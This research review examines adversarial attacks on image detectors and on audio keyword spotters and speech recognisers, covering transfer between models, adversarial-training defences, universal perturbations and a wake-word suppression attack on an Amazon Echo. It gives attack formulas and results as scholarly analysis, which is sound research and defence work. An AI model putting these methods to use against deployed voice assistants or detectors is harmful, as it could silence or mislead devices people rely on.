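ViTDet lost 15.9 points, or about 31% of its score, although the attacker used neither its head nor its fine-tuned weights. This may underestimate the effect, because the researchers altered only the upper-left 448 by 448 pixels and left any objects outside that region unchanged. But the attack by Naseer and colleagues lowered ViTDet's score by only 5.7 points with the same source and target. Zheng and colleagues had set it to disrupt a middle layer, which is not where an MAE transformer is weakest. Shared weights therefore helped the attacker much less when the attack was poorly chosen.

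The new attack had almost no advantage over PAP on the detector, even though PAP uses the same perturbation for every image. The detector experiment also lacks two useful controls, random noise and perturbations from a transformer with the same design but different weights. Without the second control, we can't tell how much of the damage depended on shared weights.

The classifier experiments give better evidence on this point because they vary how much fine-tuning changes the backbone. LoRA, an alternative to full fine-tuning, keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a transformer trained with the DINO method, PAP caused an average error of 23.0% after full fine-tuning and 48.7% after LoRA. The models' error on clean images differed by about 1.5 percentage points, too little to explain the gap. Zheng and colleagues also found that LoRA left the features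 closer to those of the original backbone.

The reported success rates for classifiers also count images that the model got wrong before the attack. The new attack averaged 93.1% after full fine-tuning, but on one of the ten datasets, a collection of aircraft photographs, a fully fine-tuned MAE model already misclassified about 52% of clean images.

### Does a robust backbone make a robust detector?

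If detectors inherit weaknesses from their backbones, they might inherit robustness too. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tested this with adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered during training. Earlier researchers had trained detectors this way but started from ordinary backbones. Li and colleagues changed the recipe as follows:

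1. Start with a backbone that has already had adversarial training as an ImageNet classifier.
2. Give the whole detector adversarial training on detection images, but adjust the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate, so that it keeps most of what it has learned.

The scores here are AP50, a version of average precision that counts a box as well placed if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The attack was 20-step PGD on the detector's classification loss. On PASCAL VOC with an ε of 8/255, it cut an ordinary Faster R-CNN's score from 80.4 to 0.1. The older recipe, adversarial training from an ordinary backbone, raised the score under attack to 19.0, and the new recipe raised it to 32.2. On clean images, the older recipe scored 58.5 and the new one 69.7, both below the ordinary detector's 80.4.

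The slower learning rate was essential with AdamW, the training algorithm Li and colleagues chose. When they fine-tuned the robust backbone at the normal rate, the detector scored 21.2 under attack, barely better than the 20.0 it scored with an ordinary backbone and the same algorithm. With the robust backbone frozen, it scored 30.0. Fast fine-tuning can evidently erase inherited robustness, much as full fine-tuning weakened the attacks computed on public backbones.

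Li and colleagues then varied the head and the backbone separately, on COCO with an ε of 4/255. FCOS is a one-pass detector without anchors, and DN-DETR is a later version of DETR. ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional backbone than ResNet-50. As a classifier under attack, it had an accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50.

| Detector | ResNet-50, clean AP50 | ResNet-50, under attack | ConvNeXt-T, clean AP50 | ConvNeXt-T, under attack |
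|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 55.4 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 53.8 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 |

Changing the backbone raised the score under attack by 4.3 to 6.9 points, while changing the head moved it by at most 2.5. Part of the improvement came from better accuracy on clean images, but the detectors with ConvNeXt-T also kept a larger share of their clean scores when attacked.

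Perturbations also transferred between these six robust detectors, and again transferred better when only the head differed. But sharing a backbone sometimes made little difference. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 scored about 34 under perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors and 35.3 to 35.9 under those from the ConvNeXt-T detectors.

The strength of the attack also affects how robust a defence appears. AARD, an earlier defence, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 under attack, but the score fell to 0.7 when Li and colleagues kept the same ε and made PGD's steps a quarter as large. None of their experiments combined a robust backbone with ordinary fine-tuning, as even the detector with a frozen backbone had an adversarially trained head. A company that downloads a robust backbone and fine-tunes it in the usual way therefore can't assume that its detector will be robust.

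## Do attack methods built for image classifiers work on keyword spotters?

Attack methods built for image classifiers work on recorded clips with few changes. The fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have all caused errors in speech models. Making the perturbation quiet enough to go unnoticed is harder than hiding one in an image. Fooling a device that listens continuously is also harder, because the attacker doesn't know when someone will speak.

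### The front end

An attacker can change the sound that reaches a keyword spotter's microphone, but not the spectrogram or MFCCs that the front end computes from it. For one frame x of the sound wave, the front end computes the MFCCs as

c = D · log( M · |Sx|² )

S splits the frame into frequencies, |Sx|² is the energy at each frequency, M adds up the energy within each mel band, and D is the discrete cosine transform. The attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coefficients c just as for an image. Getting a gradient for the wave takes one more step:

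∇ₓL = Jᵀ ∇_c L

where J holds the derivative of every coefficient with respect to every sample.

Every operation in the spectrogram and MFCC calculations has a derivative, except the logarithm at zero, which programmers avoid by adding a small constant. Gradient attacks can therefore be applied directly to speech models that depend on these calculations. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) claimed the opposite in *Did you hear that?*, writing that the calculations have no usable derivative.

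The logarithm affects which changes a gradient attack makes. Adding one unit of energy to a band that already has 100 raises its logarithm by only 0.01, but adding it to a band that has 1 raises the logarithm by 0.69. The attack may therefore concentrate on quiet bands, where the speech does little to hide the added sound.

### A search without gradients

Because they thought gradients unavailable, Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's output probabilities. Their target was a small convolutional keyword spotter with about 90% accuracy on Speech Commands. The search has five steps:

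1. Make many copies of a clip and add random noise to some of the samples in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability of the word the attacker wants.
3. Choose pairs of copies at random, favouring those with a high probability.
4. Combine each pair into a new copy, and occasionally add a little more noise.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model gives the wanted word, or give up after 500 rounds.

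The noise changed only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, so no sample could move by more than 0.4% of the full range. A pixel can move by about 6% under the usual limit of 16/255.

Alzantot and colleagues took 500 clips, 50 for each of ten command words, and tried to make a keyword spotter misclassify each clip as each of the nine other words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. Producing an altered clip took a median of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. When any wrong word counted as a success, the attack always worked.

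They also asked 23 people to label 1,500 of the successful clips. The listeners chose the original word 89% of the time, the attacker's word 0.6% of the time and some other word 9.4% of the time. The study had no unaltered clips for comparison, so some of these mistakes may be due to poor recordings. Listeners who recognised the word may still have noticed the noise.

The experiment shows that a convolutional keyword spotter is easy to fool, but since it didn't use a gradient attack, it isn't evidence that such attacks carry over from image classifiers. It also assumes that the attacker can see the probability of every word, which a device that only wakes up or stays silent doesn't reveal.

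### Gradients through the front end

Later researchers did compute the gradient all the way back to the sound. In *Cortical Features for Defense Against Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Kavalerov, Zheng and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a wake-word network from published descriptions of Amazon's Alexa. They attacked it with universal perturbations, which they found using ready-made implementations of the fast gradient sign method, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack from IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Each attack reduced the network's accuracy, and louder perturbations reduced it more.

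This network consists mostly of fully connected layers, with shortcuts that let part of the input skip a layer, and isn't convolutional. The attacks evidently need a gradient rather than any particular architecture, so they can work on a keyword spotter even if its network is a different kind from an image classifier's.

Kavalerov and colleagues also tested whether changing the front end would protect the network. They added 48 fixed filters modelled on how nerve cells in the auditory cortex respond to sound. At the same level of distortion, perturbations computed for the new network always did less damage than those computed for the original one. The filters reduced accuracy only slightly. Both networks missed 5% of wake words when tuned to one false alarm per hour, though at one false alarm per ten hours the new network missed 10% and the original 7%. The front end can therefore make an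 attack harder, even though it doesn't block the gradient.

### Attacking the spectrogram as if it were a picture

The attacker can also treat the spectrogram as an image, perturb it with an ordinary image attack, and then try to build a sound that matches the result. This avoids differentiating the front end, but the altered spectrogram may not correspond to any real sound. In the *Hello Edge* front end, for example, each frame overlaps the next by half, so nearly every sample belongs to two frames, and an attacker can't change one column of the spectrogram without affecting its neighbours.

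Spectrograms also omit phase, which is the position of each frequency within its cycle. MFCCs omit much more. The *Hello Edge* front end, for example, reduces 16,000 samples to 490 numbers. Many different sounds produce nearly the same grid, so software that reverses the calculation has to estimate the missing detail. When the front end processes the rebuilt sound, the resulting grid may no longer contain the perturbation that fooled the network.

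An experiment in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) shows that an attack on spectrograms can still work after they are turned back into sound. It used a convolutional network with 99% accuracy on four words from Speech Commands, "up", "down", "left" and "right". PGD altered the spectrograms, with a limit on the Euclidean size of the change. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, which estimates the missing phase by repeated adjustment, then turned the altered spectrograms back into sound. The network's accuracy was 0% on spectrograms computed from that sound. These were plain spectrograms, which keep more detail than MFCCs, and telling four words apart is easier than the standard twelve-class test.

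Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested the same idea on music, not keywords. They trained a two-dimensional convolutional network on spectrograms and a one-dimensional one on raw sound waves to sort 30-second clips into ten genres, such as blues and metal. For the attacks, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its iterative version, I-FGSM.

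I-FGSM, an image attack used here without adaptation, lowered the two-dimensional network's accuracy on mel spectrograms from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But Koerich and colleagues couldn't make usable sound from these spectrograms. Even without an attack, reconstructing the audio with Griffin-Lim left errors with more than a third of the music's amplitude.

They therefore rebuilt the sound from another set of altered spectrograms, without mel bands, and reused the phase of the original recording. Rebuilding clean recordings barely changed the one-dimensional network's score, which was 78.29% on the rebuilt versions and 77.99% on the originals. On sound rebuilt after the fast gradient sign attack, the network scored 27.91%.

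This second result is an example of perturbation transfer, though it may partly reflect ordinary noise, since the experiment had no control with random noise of equal loudness. I-FGSM, whose perturbations were quieter, fooled the two-dimensional network more often than the fast gradient sign method did, but harmed the one-dimensional network less, leaving it at 33.35%.

### What a listener notices

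Researchers often report the size of an audio perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀( P(x) / P(v) )

P is the root-mean-square amplitude, x is the recording and v is the perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has a tenth of the recording's amplitude, and at 40 dB a hundredth. Some earlier researchers treated 20 dB as the point at which a perturbation becomes inaudible.

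Listening tests don't support that threshold. Koerich and colleagues' perturbations averaged 14.6 dB for the fast gradient sign method and 20.2 dB for its iterative version. Four listeners compared altered and clean versions of the same songs, and on average they heard a difference in every pair. Most described a slight background noise that didn't change the genre. Kavalerov and colleagues report that their perturbations were audible even at 25 dB, as a hiss like the sound of "s" or "f". Koerich and colleagues' altered spectrograms looked identical to the originals, so a perturbation that is invisible in a spectrogram may still be audible.

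A single ratio for the whole recording also ignores masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, included masking in the attack's loss. Their penalty is

L_η = average over frequencies k of max( p(k) − η(k), 0 )

where p(k) is the perturbation's power at frequency k and η(k) is the highest power that the original sound would hide there. The penalty is zero as long as the perturbation stays below the masking threshold at every frequency. An attacker can then add more energy where the speech is loud and less where it is quiet, whereas ε limits every pixel equally.

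### One perturbation for many commands

An attacker who computes a perturbation for a particular recording needs that recording first, so this kind of attack can't play while the person is still speaking. A universal perturbation removes this requirement. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues computed such perturbations in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) for the model that won a public speech-recognition contest based on Speech Commands. The model is convolutional and takes the raw waveform as input, so the attack didn't have to pass through a fixed front end.

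The first method came from computer vision. It goes through the training clips one at a time and skips any that the model already misclassifies with the current perturbation added. For each of the others, it finds the smallest extra change that makes the model misclassify the clip, adds this change to the perturbation, and scales the total down if it exceeds the limit. The attack that finds each extra change also came from image research.

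The second method resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack, but measures the size of the perturbation by its loudness:

minimise SPL(v) + c · max( f_y − max f_j , −κ )

SPL(v) is the perturbation's sound level in decibels, f_y is the model's score for the correct word, and max f_j is the highest score for any other word. The constant c sets the balance between loudness and attack success, and κ is the margin by which the wrong word must outscore the correct one.

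Abdoli and colleagues computed the perturbations from 3,000 clips and tested them on about 158,000 others. The vision method changed the model's answer on 83.4% of the test clips and the new method on 87.5%. When the aim was a particular wrong word, the vision method had a success rate of 85.5% and the new method 85.0%. The perturbations were quieter than those in the music experiment, with signal-to-noise ratios between 26.7 and 28.5 dB.

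The untargeted perturbations reduced the model's accuracy to about 19%. Random guessing among its 32 classes would score only about 3%, though Abdoli and colleagues call the two close. The vision method did almost as well as the one designed for sound, which is good evidence that the method transfers to audio.

### From a clip to a live stream

In a test on one-second clips, the perturbation and the recording start at the same moment. Outside the laboratory, the attacker doesn't know when the person will speak, and the sound takes time to reach the microphone. Travelling 10 metres delays it by about 29 milliseconds, or 233 samples at a rate of 8,000 a second. A perturbation that depends on exact alignment may fail after such a shift.

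Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023), in *AudioFool*, avoided this problem by limiting the attack to steady, repeating sounds, which are much the same no matter when the recording starts. They used the image attack DeepFool to choose the mix of frequencies. They tested two models trained on 35 words from Speech Commands, both about 92% accurate on clean clips. AudioNet is a convolutional network that takes the raw waveform. SpecCRNN passes MFCCs through two convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which carries forward information from earlier frames.

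| Model under direct attack | Answers changed by an unrestricted perturbation | Answers changed by a steady sound |
|---|---|---|
| AudioNet (raw wave) | 73% | 95.7% |
| SpecCRNN (MFCCs) | 74% | 53% |

DeepFool worked on both AudioNet and SpecCRNN, one of which has an MFCC front end. Fakih and colleagues conclude that attacks built from frequencies are stronger than attacks that alter the waveform directly, but their results support this only for AudioNet. A steady sound is also a waveform, so the unrestricted waveform search could have found the same perturbations, and its lower score on AudioNet means the search was less effective. The frequency attack does not depend on timing, but it succeeded much less often on SpecCRNN.

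The researchers then played test clips through a laptop and recorded them on a tablet, in a quiet suburb and in a busy university building. In half the recordings, a second loudspeaker played an attack at the same time. Before testing the attacks, they retrained both models on clean recordings made this way until accuracy returned to its earlier level, so a poor microphone can't explain the errors. Steady sounds still did better than unrestricted perturbations against AudioNet, by up to 12.7 percentage points, compared with up to 20.2 in software. This advantage appeared at signal-to-noise ratios between 4 and 15 dB, where the perturbation is much louder than in Abdoli and colleagues' tests. Below 4 dB, either kind of perturbation drowned out the speech.

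#### A test on a real device

Li and colleagues tried to stop an Amazon Echo from hearing its wake word. They didn't have Amazon's weights, so they built a similar model from published descriptions and ran PGD on it. The attack adjusted the notes of a short piece of synthetic guitar music instead of individual audio samples. They also included simulated room echoes in the computation, and without them the music lost its effect on the device.

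Li and colleagues report that the music lowered the Echo's F1 score from 92.5% to 11.0% on 100 samples. F1 combines recall, the share of wake words the device detects, with precision, the share of its detections that are correct. The reported precision of 0.11 is puzzling because it means about eight false alarms for every correct detection, yet they describe false alarms as fairly uncommon.

Their counts of how often the device responded are clearer. The Echo responded to 14 of 90 wake words when the attack music played 2.3 metres away, at about the same volume as the speaker's voice. It responded to 89 of 90 when random music from the same synthesiser played in the same place at the same volume. This is a strong control because the two kinds of music differ only in their notes. The attack worked better when the music was closer or louder, and had no effect if the music started a second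 after the wake word.

These results are for one product in 2019, with two people speaking. The attack only made the assistant miss its name, which is a more modest goal than making it wake up or obey a false command.

### Small devices

Most keyword spotters run on cheap chips that store weights and features as 8-bit or 16-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers, a conversion called quantisation. The rounding might erase a small perturbation, so an attack that works on the original network could fail on the quantised version in an earbud.

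Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested ten attacks on three networks for microcontrollers, which are simple processors, but none of the tests used keywords. They took two of the networks from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark that covers images and sound, and kept only its image tasks because perturbations are easier to inspect in pictures. One of their datasets is called Visual Wake Words, but its task is to decide whether a photograph contains a person.

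The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The Square attack adds random squares of colour and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two versions of PGD.

| Attack | 32-bit network | 16-bit network | 8-bit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 88.2 | 87.5 |
| Square, run on each network separately | 6.1 | 16.4 | 82.3 |
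| Square, images made on the 32-bit network | 6.1 | 37.4 | 29.9 |
| DeepFool, images made on the 32-bit network | 6.6 | 46.1 | 78.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞), images made on the 32-bit network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| AutoAttack, images made on the 32-bit network | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |

The 8-bit network looks robust when the Square attack runs on it directly, but images made on the 32-bit network fool it far more often. Rounding hides the weakness without removing it, because a slight change to the image often leaves the rounded output exactly the same, giving the attack no information about which changes help. Costa and Pinto found that 88% of the estimated gradient values were zero for the 8-bit network, compared with 70% for the 32-bit one.

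Quantisation protected against DeepFool, whose changes are so small that rounding can undo them. It gave almost no protection against AutoAttack or the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other two networks, which recognise people and diseased coffee plants, were depthwise-separable like the *Hello Edge* keyword spotter. At 8 bits, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced both to 3.3% accuracy. A quantised keyword spotter would probably be vulnerable too, but its front end and much smaller input could change the result, so it needs to be tested separately.

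Until recently, there was little research on the security of such small systems. In *TinyML Security*, Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted about 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers between 2015 and 2023, only 9 of which dealt with security. They also note that little is known about how compressing a network affects its robustness.

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack against three MLPerf Tiny models on two microcontrollers, aiming to detect the attacks from the chip's power consumption. They report detecting 99.98% of adversarial examples with no false alarms. Their opening demonstration uses an image classifier. The keyword-spotter attacks described above date from 2018 to 2023, so they weren't tested on the compact designs of 2026, such as Samsung's spotter for earbuds or *CircleMatch*.

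Designers of keyword spotters have also used image attacks to improve their models. López-Espejo and colleagues describe a system that had far fewer false alarms and missed words after it was retrained on examples made with the fast gradient sign method. In noisy rooms and at a distance from the microphone, adding a penalty to the loss for the same purpose worked better than retraining for a DS-CNN. These gains are in everyday accuracy, and the models may still fail under a new attack. Such training suits small devices because, as Costa and Pinto point out, it adds no computation once the model is running.

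## Do audio perturbations carry over between speech models, and could an image perturbation reach one?

Audio perturbations transfer well between some speech models and not at all between others, and much depends on the attacker's goal. A perturbation made on one model can often make another get a word wrong, but it rarely makes the other model produce a whole sentence of the attacker's choice, even if the two have the same design and training data. There appears to be no published test of whether a perturbation made on an image classifier affects a keyword spotter.

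Most of this research concerns speech recognisers, which transcribe whole sentences. Like many keyword spotters, they usually have an MFCC front end and convolutional layers, but they also have a recurrent layer and output a character for every short frame of sound. A decoder then turns a string such as "ccaaat" into "cat".

### Forcing a chosen sentence

In *SoK*, an overview of attacks on speech systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether attacks transfer between copies of DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. The copies had the same design, settings and training data, and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used an audio version of the Carlini-Wagner attack to make one copy transcribe them as phrases such as "open the door".

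None of the 17,243 resulting clips made another copy produce the attacker's phrase, even among its ten most likely transcriptions. PGD produced another 239,968 clips, and none of them transferred either. Using the same seed for the source and target models made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics processors used for training, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so two models with the same starting weights still end up different.

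Transfer did occur when the attack aimed at the source model's second-choice transcription. For "Mary had a little lamb", this might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Clips that the source model transcribed this way with high confidence transferred 40% of the time, and low-confidence clips 6.5% of the time. The perturbations had some effect on other copies, but too little to impose an unrelated sentence. A transfer counted only if the target produced exactly the attacker's text, so the clips may have changed the other copies' transcriptions even where the transfer rate was zero.

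### The case for transfer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, dispute this conclusion. They suspected that the earlier perturbations were too closely fitted to one model. They ran the same kind of gradient attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added a method designed to help perturbations survive playback in a room, and hid ten phrases in two-second clips of songs. Five of the phrases transferred to other recognisers.

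| Phrase | Clips that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Of these, fooled Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 87 |

These figures make transfer look stronger than it was. A clip counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's five. The clips for each phrase were also saved every ten rounds during a single attack on one piece of music, so the 141 successes for "where is my car" are closer to one independent success than to 141.

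The lenient measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues also checked the ten most likely transcriptions and found no transfer. The perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB, and this may have helped transfer as much as the added robustness did.

Sharing a design didn't reliably help a perturbation transfer. "Turn off the light" fooled Microsoft's service, whose design the attackers didn't know, in 87 of 92 cases, but never fooled the next version of DeepSpeech. The perturbation may have partly imitated the spoken phrase, which a good recogniser of any design could pick up. Chen and colleagues found that the attack timed the letters of "weather" more like ordinary speech in one- and two-second clips than in four-second clips, and that two-second clips gave the best results. A listening test could check this. If people also hear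 "turn off the light" in the music, the clip is closer to a hidden recording than to an adversarial example.

The two studies are compatible. A loud, robust perturbation can sometimes transfer a short phrase to another recogniser, but the standard attack, run on ordinary speech, transferred no phrases in a much larger test.

### What limits transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) investigated why speech recognisers resist transferred attacks in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They started with a much simpler model, with about 250,000 weights, that recognised the spoken digits one to nine from Speech Commands. They trained five copies with identical settings, attacked each one, and measured how often the other four gave the attacker's chosen digit. They then changed one feature of the system at a time and retrained all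 five copies after each change.

| Change | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer in place of the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per clip in place of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits in place of one | 4% |

The last row is about what we would expect if each word transferred independently. If one word transfers with probability q, then a sequence of n words transfers with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.42 and n = 4, this gives 3.1%, close to the measured 4%. For a 15-word sentence, the probability would be about two in a million.

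Length alone doesn't explain the failures with DeepSpeech. At the 19% rate measured with 30 words, three-word phrases should transfer about 0.7% of the time. The DeepSpeech experiment included 2,253 clips aimed at "open the door", so about 15 should have worked. DeepSpeech's larger vocabulary and network probably account for some of the difference. Abdullah and colleagues also trained large convolutional recognisers without recurrent layers, on 1,000 hours of speech, and again found no transfer, so removing the recurrent layer isn't enough to make attacks transfer in a full-sized system.

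Most of the keyword spotters described earlier are convolutional and give one label per clip, the two features that raised transfer most. The experiment changed only one feature at a time, so it doesn't show how well perturbations transfer when a model has both, or when it also has an MFCC front end and more words. It also tested only copies of one design trained on the same data.

The attack setup also favoured transfer because it penalised large perturbations without capping their size, and the researchers kept only clips that the source model labelled with more than 99% confidence. They saved a clip every 50 rounds for 500 rounds, so the 4,050 clips in the control experiment came from only about 400 separate attacks. The large differences between rows are probably real, but the exact percentages may not hold for quieter perturbations.

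For comparison, the researchers also trained five small convolutional image classifiers on handwritten digits, each with about as many weights as the speech model. Targeted perturbations transferred between these classifiers 100% of the time, even when the perturbations' size was limited. The transfer rate for the speech model with one label per clip was within a percentage point of this, so much of the apparent difference between sound and images may come from what the models have to output.

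### Between keyword spotters

Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between three keyword spotters with different designs, all trained on Speech Commands, in *Time Shuffle*. They built the attacks on BC-ResNet, a compact convolutional network, and tried them on the Keyword Transformer and on Wav2KWS, which builds on a network already trained on speech. Any wrong label counted as a success, and each audio sample could change by up to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

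They also attacked speech recognisers under the same limit, using a wav2vec model as the source and two recognisers, Conformer and CRDNN, as targets. The standard measure for recognisers is word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words. All figures in the table are percentages.

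| Perturbation | Wav2KWS, clips mislabelled | Keyword Transformer, clips mislabelled | Conformer, WER | CRDNN, WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| I-FGSM | 43.0 | 50.3 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| Time Shuffle | 56.1 | 58.6 | 24.5 | 26.3 |

I-FGSM, the iterative image attack, made the Keyword Transformer mislabel half the clips, although the transformer doesn't share BC-ResNet's convolutional design. Under the same attack, the recognisers still transcribed most words correctly. This fits the finding that single-label models are easier to attack, though the two halves of the table use different source models and measures.

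Time Shuffle is based on the observation that speech models often still work when the sound is out of order. BC-ResNet labelled 95.5% of normal clips correctly, and 88% after Deng and colleagues cut each clip into three pieces and rearranged them. The Keyword Transformer's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98%. The models evidently rely more on short stretches of sound than on their order, so a perturbation that disrupts them should affect several models.

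In each round, the attack adds up gradients from the ordinary clip and from M shuffled copies:

g = ∇L(x + p) + w · Σₘ ∇L(τₘ(x + p))

Here p is the perturbation, τₘ is a random shuffle, and w is the weight given to the shuffled copies. The attack then changes every sample by a small step in the direction of the sign of g, as I-FGSM does. The version in the table splits each phoneme, such as the "b" in "bird", into three parts and shuffles them within the phoneme. It improved on I-FGSM by 13.1 percentage points on Wav2KWS and 8.3 on the Keyword Transformer.

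The experiment has no random-noise control, which matters because the perturbations may have been quite loud. For a recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation at the full limit of 0.03 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB. Noise that loud could confuse any spotter and account for some of the errors. The advantage of Time Shuffle over I-FGSM is better evidence of transfer, since both attacks had the same limit.

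The Amazon Echo experiment described in the previous section had such a control, which was random guitar music. The attackers computed their music on an imitation of Amazon's model, so its effect on the Echo was also a case of transfer. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that untargeted perturbations can transfer between keyword spotters. Neither experiment tested whether a perturbation can make another spotter detect a particular command.

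### Loudness and input format

Sound-event classifiers, which label noises such as a telephone or a violin, give one label per clip, as keyword spotters do. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019) found little transfer between five of these classifiers. Four took log-mel spectrograms as input and one took the raw sound wave. Perturbations from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the model they were made for nearly every time, but fooled another model at most 9.96% of the time.

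The raw-audio model was the hardest to fool with perturbations made on other models. Perturbations from three of the four spectrogram models never fooled it, and those from the fourth fooled it 0.20% of the time. The fourth was a DenseNet, the same convolutional design as the raw-audio model. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that similar inputs and similar architectures both contribute to transfer.

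The evidence about architecture is very limited. Testing 246 recordings with two attacks gave 492 altered clips per source model, so 0.20% is a single clip.

Differences in loudness also make the effect of input format harder to judge. Perturbations made on the raw-audio DenseNet fooled the three other spectrogram designs 2% to 3% of the time, compared with 0.8% to 1.6% for those made on the spectrogram DenseNet, which shares their input format. The raw-audio model's perturbations were 10 to 14 dB louder, which could easily outweigh the difference in format.

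All of these perturbations were very quiet, with average signal-to-noise ratios between about 42 and 56 dB. In the same study, white noise at 20 dB, which has about 30 times the amplitude of a perturbation at 50 dB, changed the label 21% of the time. The low transfer rates may therefore be due more to the attacks stopping at the smallest successful change than to the sound-event classifiers.

*A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Pankajakshan et al., 2020) reported that transfer between sound event classifiers has different properties from transfer in computer vision.

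### Shared pre-training

Perturbations transfer much better between full speech recognisers when they share trained weights. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared several kinds of recogniser, all trained on the same collection of audiobooks. Some used wav2vec 2.0, a transformer that learns from unlabelled speech (self-supervised pre-training) before learning to transcribe. Others used a recurrent or transformer encoder, which turns sound into features, without this pre-training.

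The table shows results for two attacks. PGD was used to cause any error, so its word error rate is measured against the correct transcript, and a high rate means the attack succeeded. The Carlini-Wagner attack was used to produce a particular sentence. Its word error rate is measured against that sentence, so a low rate means success.

| Source → target | What they share | Target's clean WER | WER under PGD | WER against attacker's sentence |
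|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder → recogniser containing it | The encoder's trained weights | 5.0 | 121 | 85.8 |
| Transformer encoder → recurrent recogniser | Training data | 5.0 | 14.1 | 95.8 |
| Recurrent encoder → transformer recogniser | Training data | 4.1 | 34.3 | 108 |
| wav2vec base, 960 hours → base, 100 hours | Pre-trained weights | 6.3 | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| wav2vec base, 100 hours → base, 960 hours | Pre-trained weights | 3.5 | 84.4 | 61.1 |
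| wav2vec base, 960 hours → large | Type of pre-training | 2.9 | 45.9 | 91.4 |
| wav2vec large → base, 960 hours | Type of pre-training | 3.5 | 37.5 | 62.7 |

The hours measure the transcribed speech used in the second stage of training. PGD perturbations at 25 dB ruined the transcripts of models that shared an encoder or pre-trained weights, and did less damage to the rest. The targeted attack partly transferred between the two base models, which produced about half of the attacker's sentence correctly. Olivier and Raj believed this was the first targeted attack to transfer between recognisers.

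Shared weights don't fully explain the transfer. The large wav2vec model differs from the base model in size and starting weights, yet its targeted perturbations partly worked on the base model. Olivier and Raj attribute this to the wav2vec design and its pre-training. Transfer from the base model to the large one was much weaker, at 91.4%, so the evidence for a general effect of pre-training is mixed.

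Another of their attacks, which works like Naseer and colleagues' feature-level attack on image classifiers, needed only the public pre-trained wav2vec base model and no transcripts. At 20 dB, these perturbations raised the word error rate of the two fine-tuned base models to 82% and 96%. The large model's rate rose only from 2.9% to 10%, and the four recognisers without self-supervised pre-training ended up between 8% and 23%. These other models serve as a rough control for noise, because the perturbations were equally loud for all of them. Most of the damage to the base models must therefore have depended on something specific to them, most likely the pre-trained weights.

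The public image backbones described earlier carry the same risk. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) studied targeted transfer between self-supervised recognisers further and also concluded that modern designs are unusually vulnerable. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve transfer by using acoustic representations, since most existing perturbations are made on individual models and transfer poorly.

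### From an image to a keyword spotter

A perturbation made for a photograph can't be added directly to a recording, because it has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, while the recording is a single list of samples. Someone first has to choose how to map pixels to cells of the spectrogram. Different mappings produce different perturbations, so we can't say whether an image perturbation transfers until the mapping is chosen.

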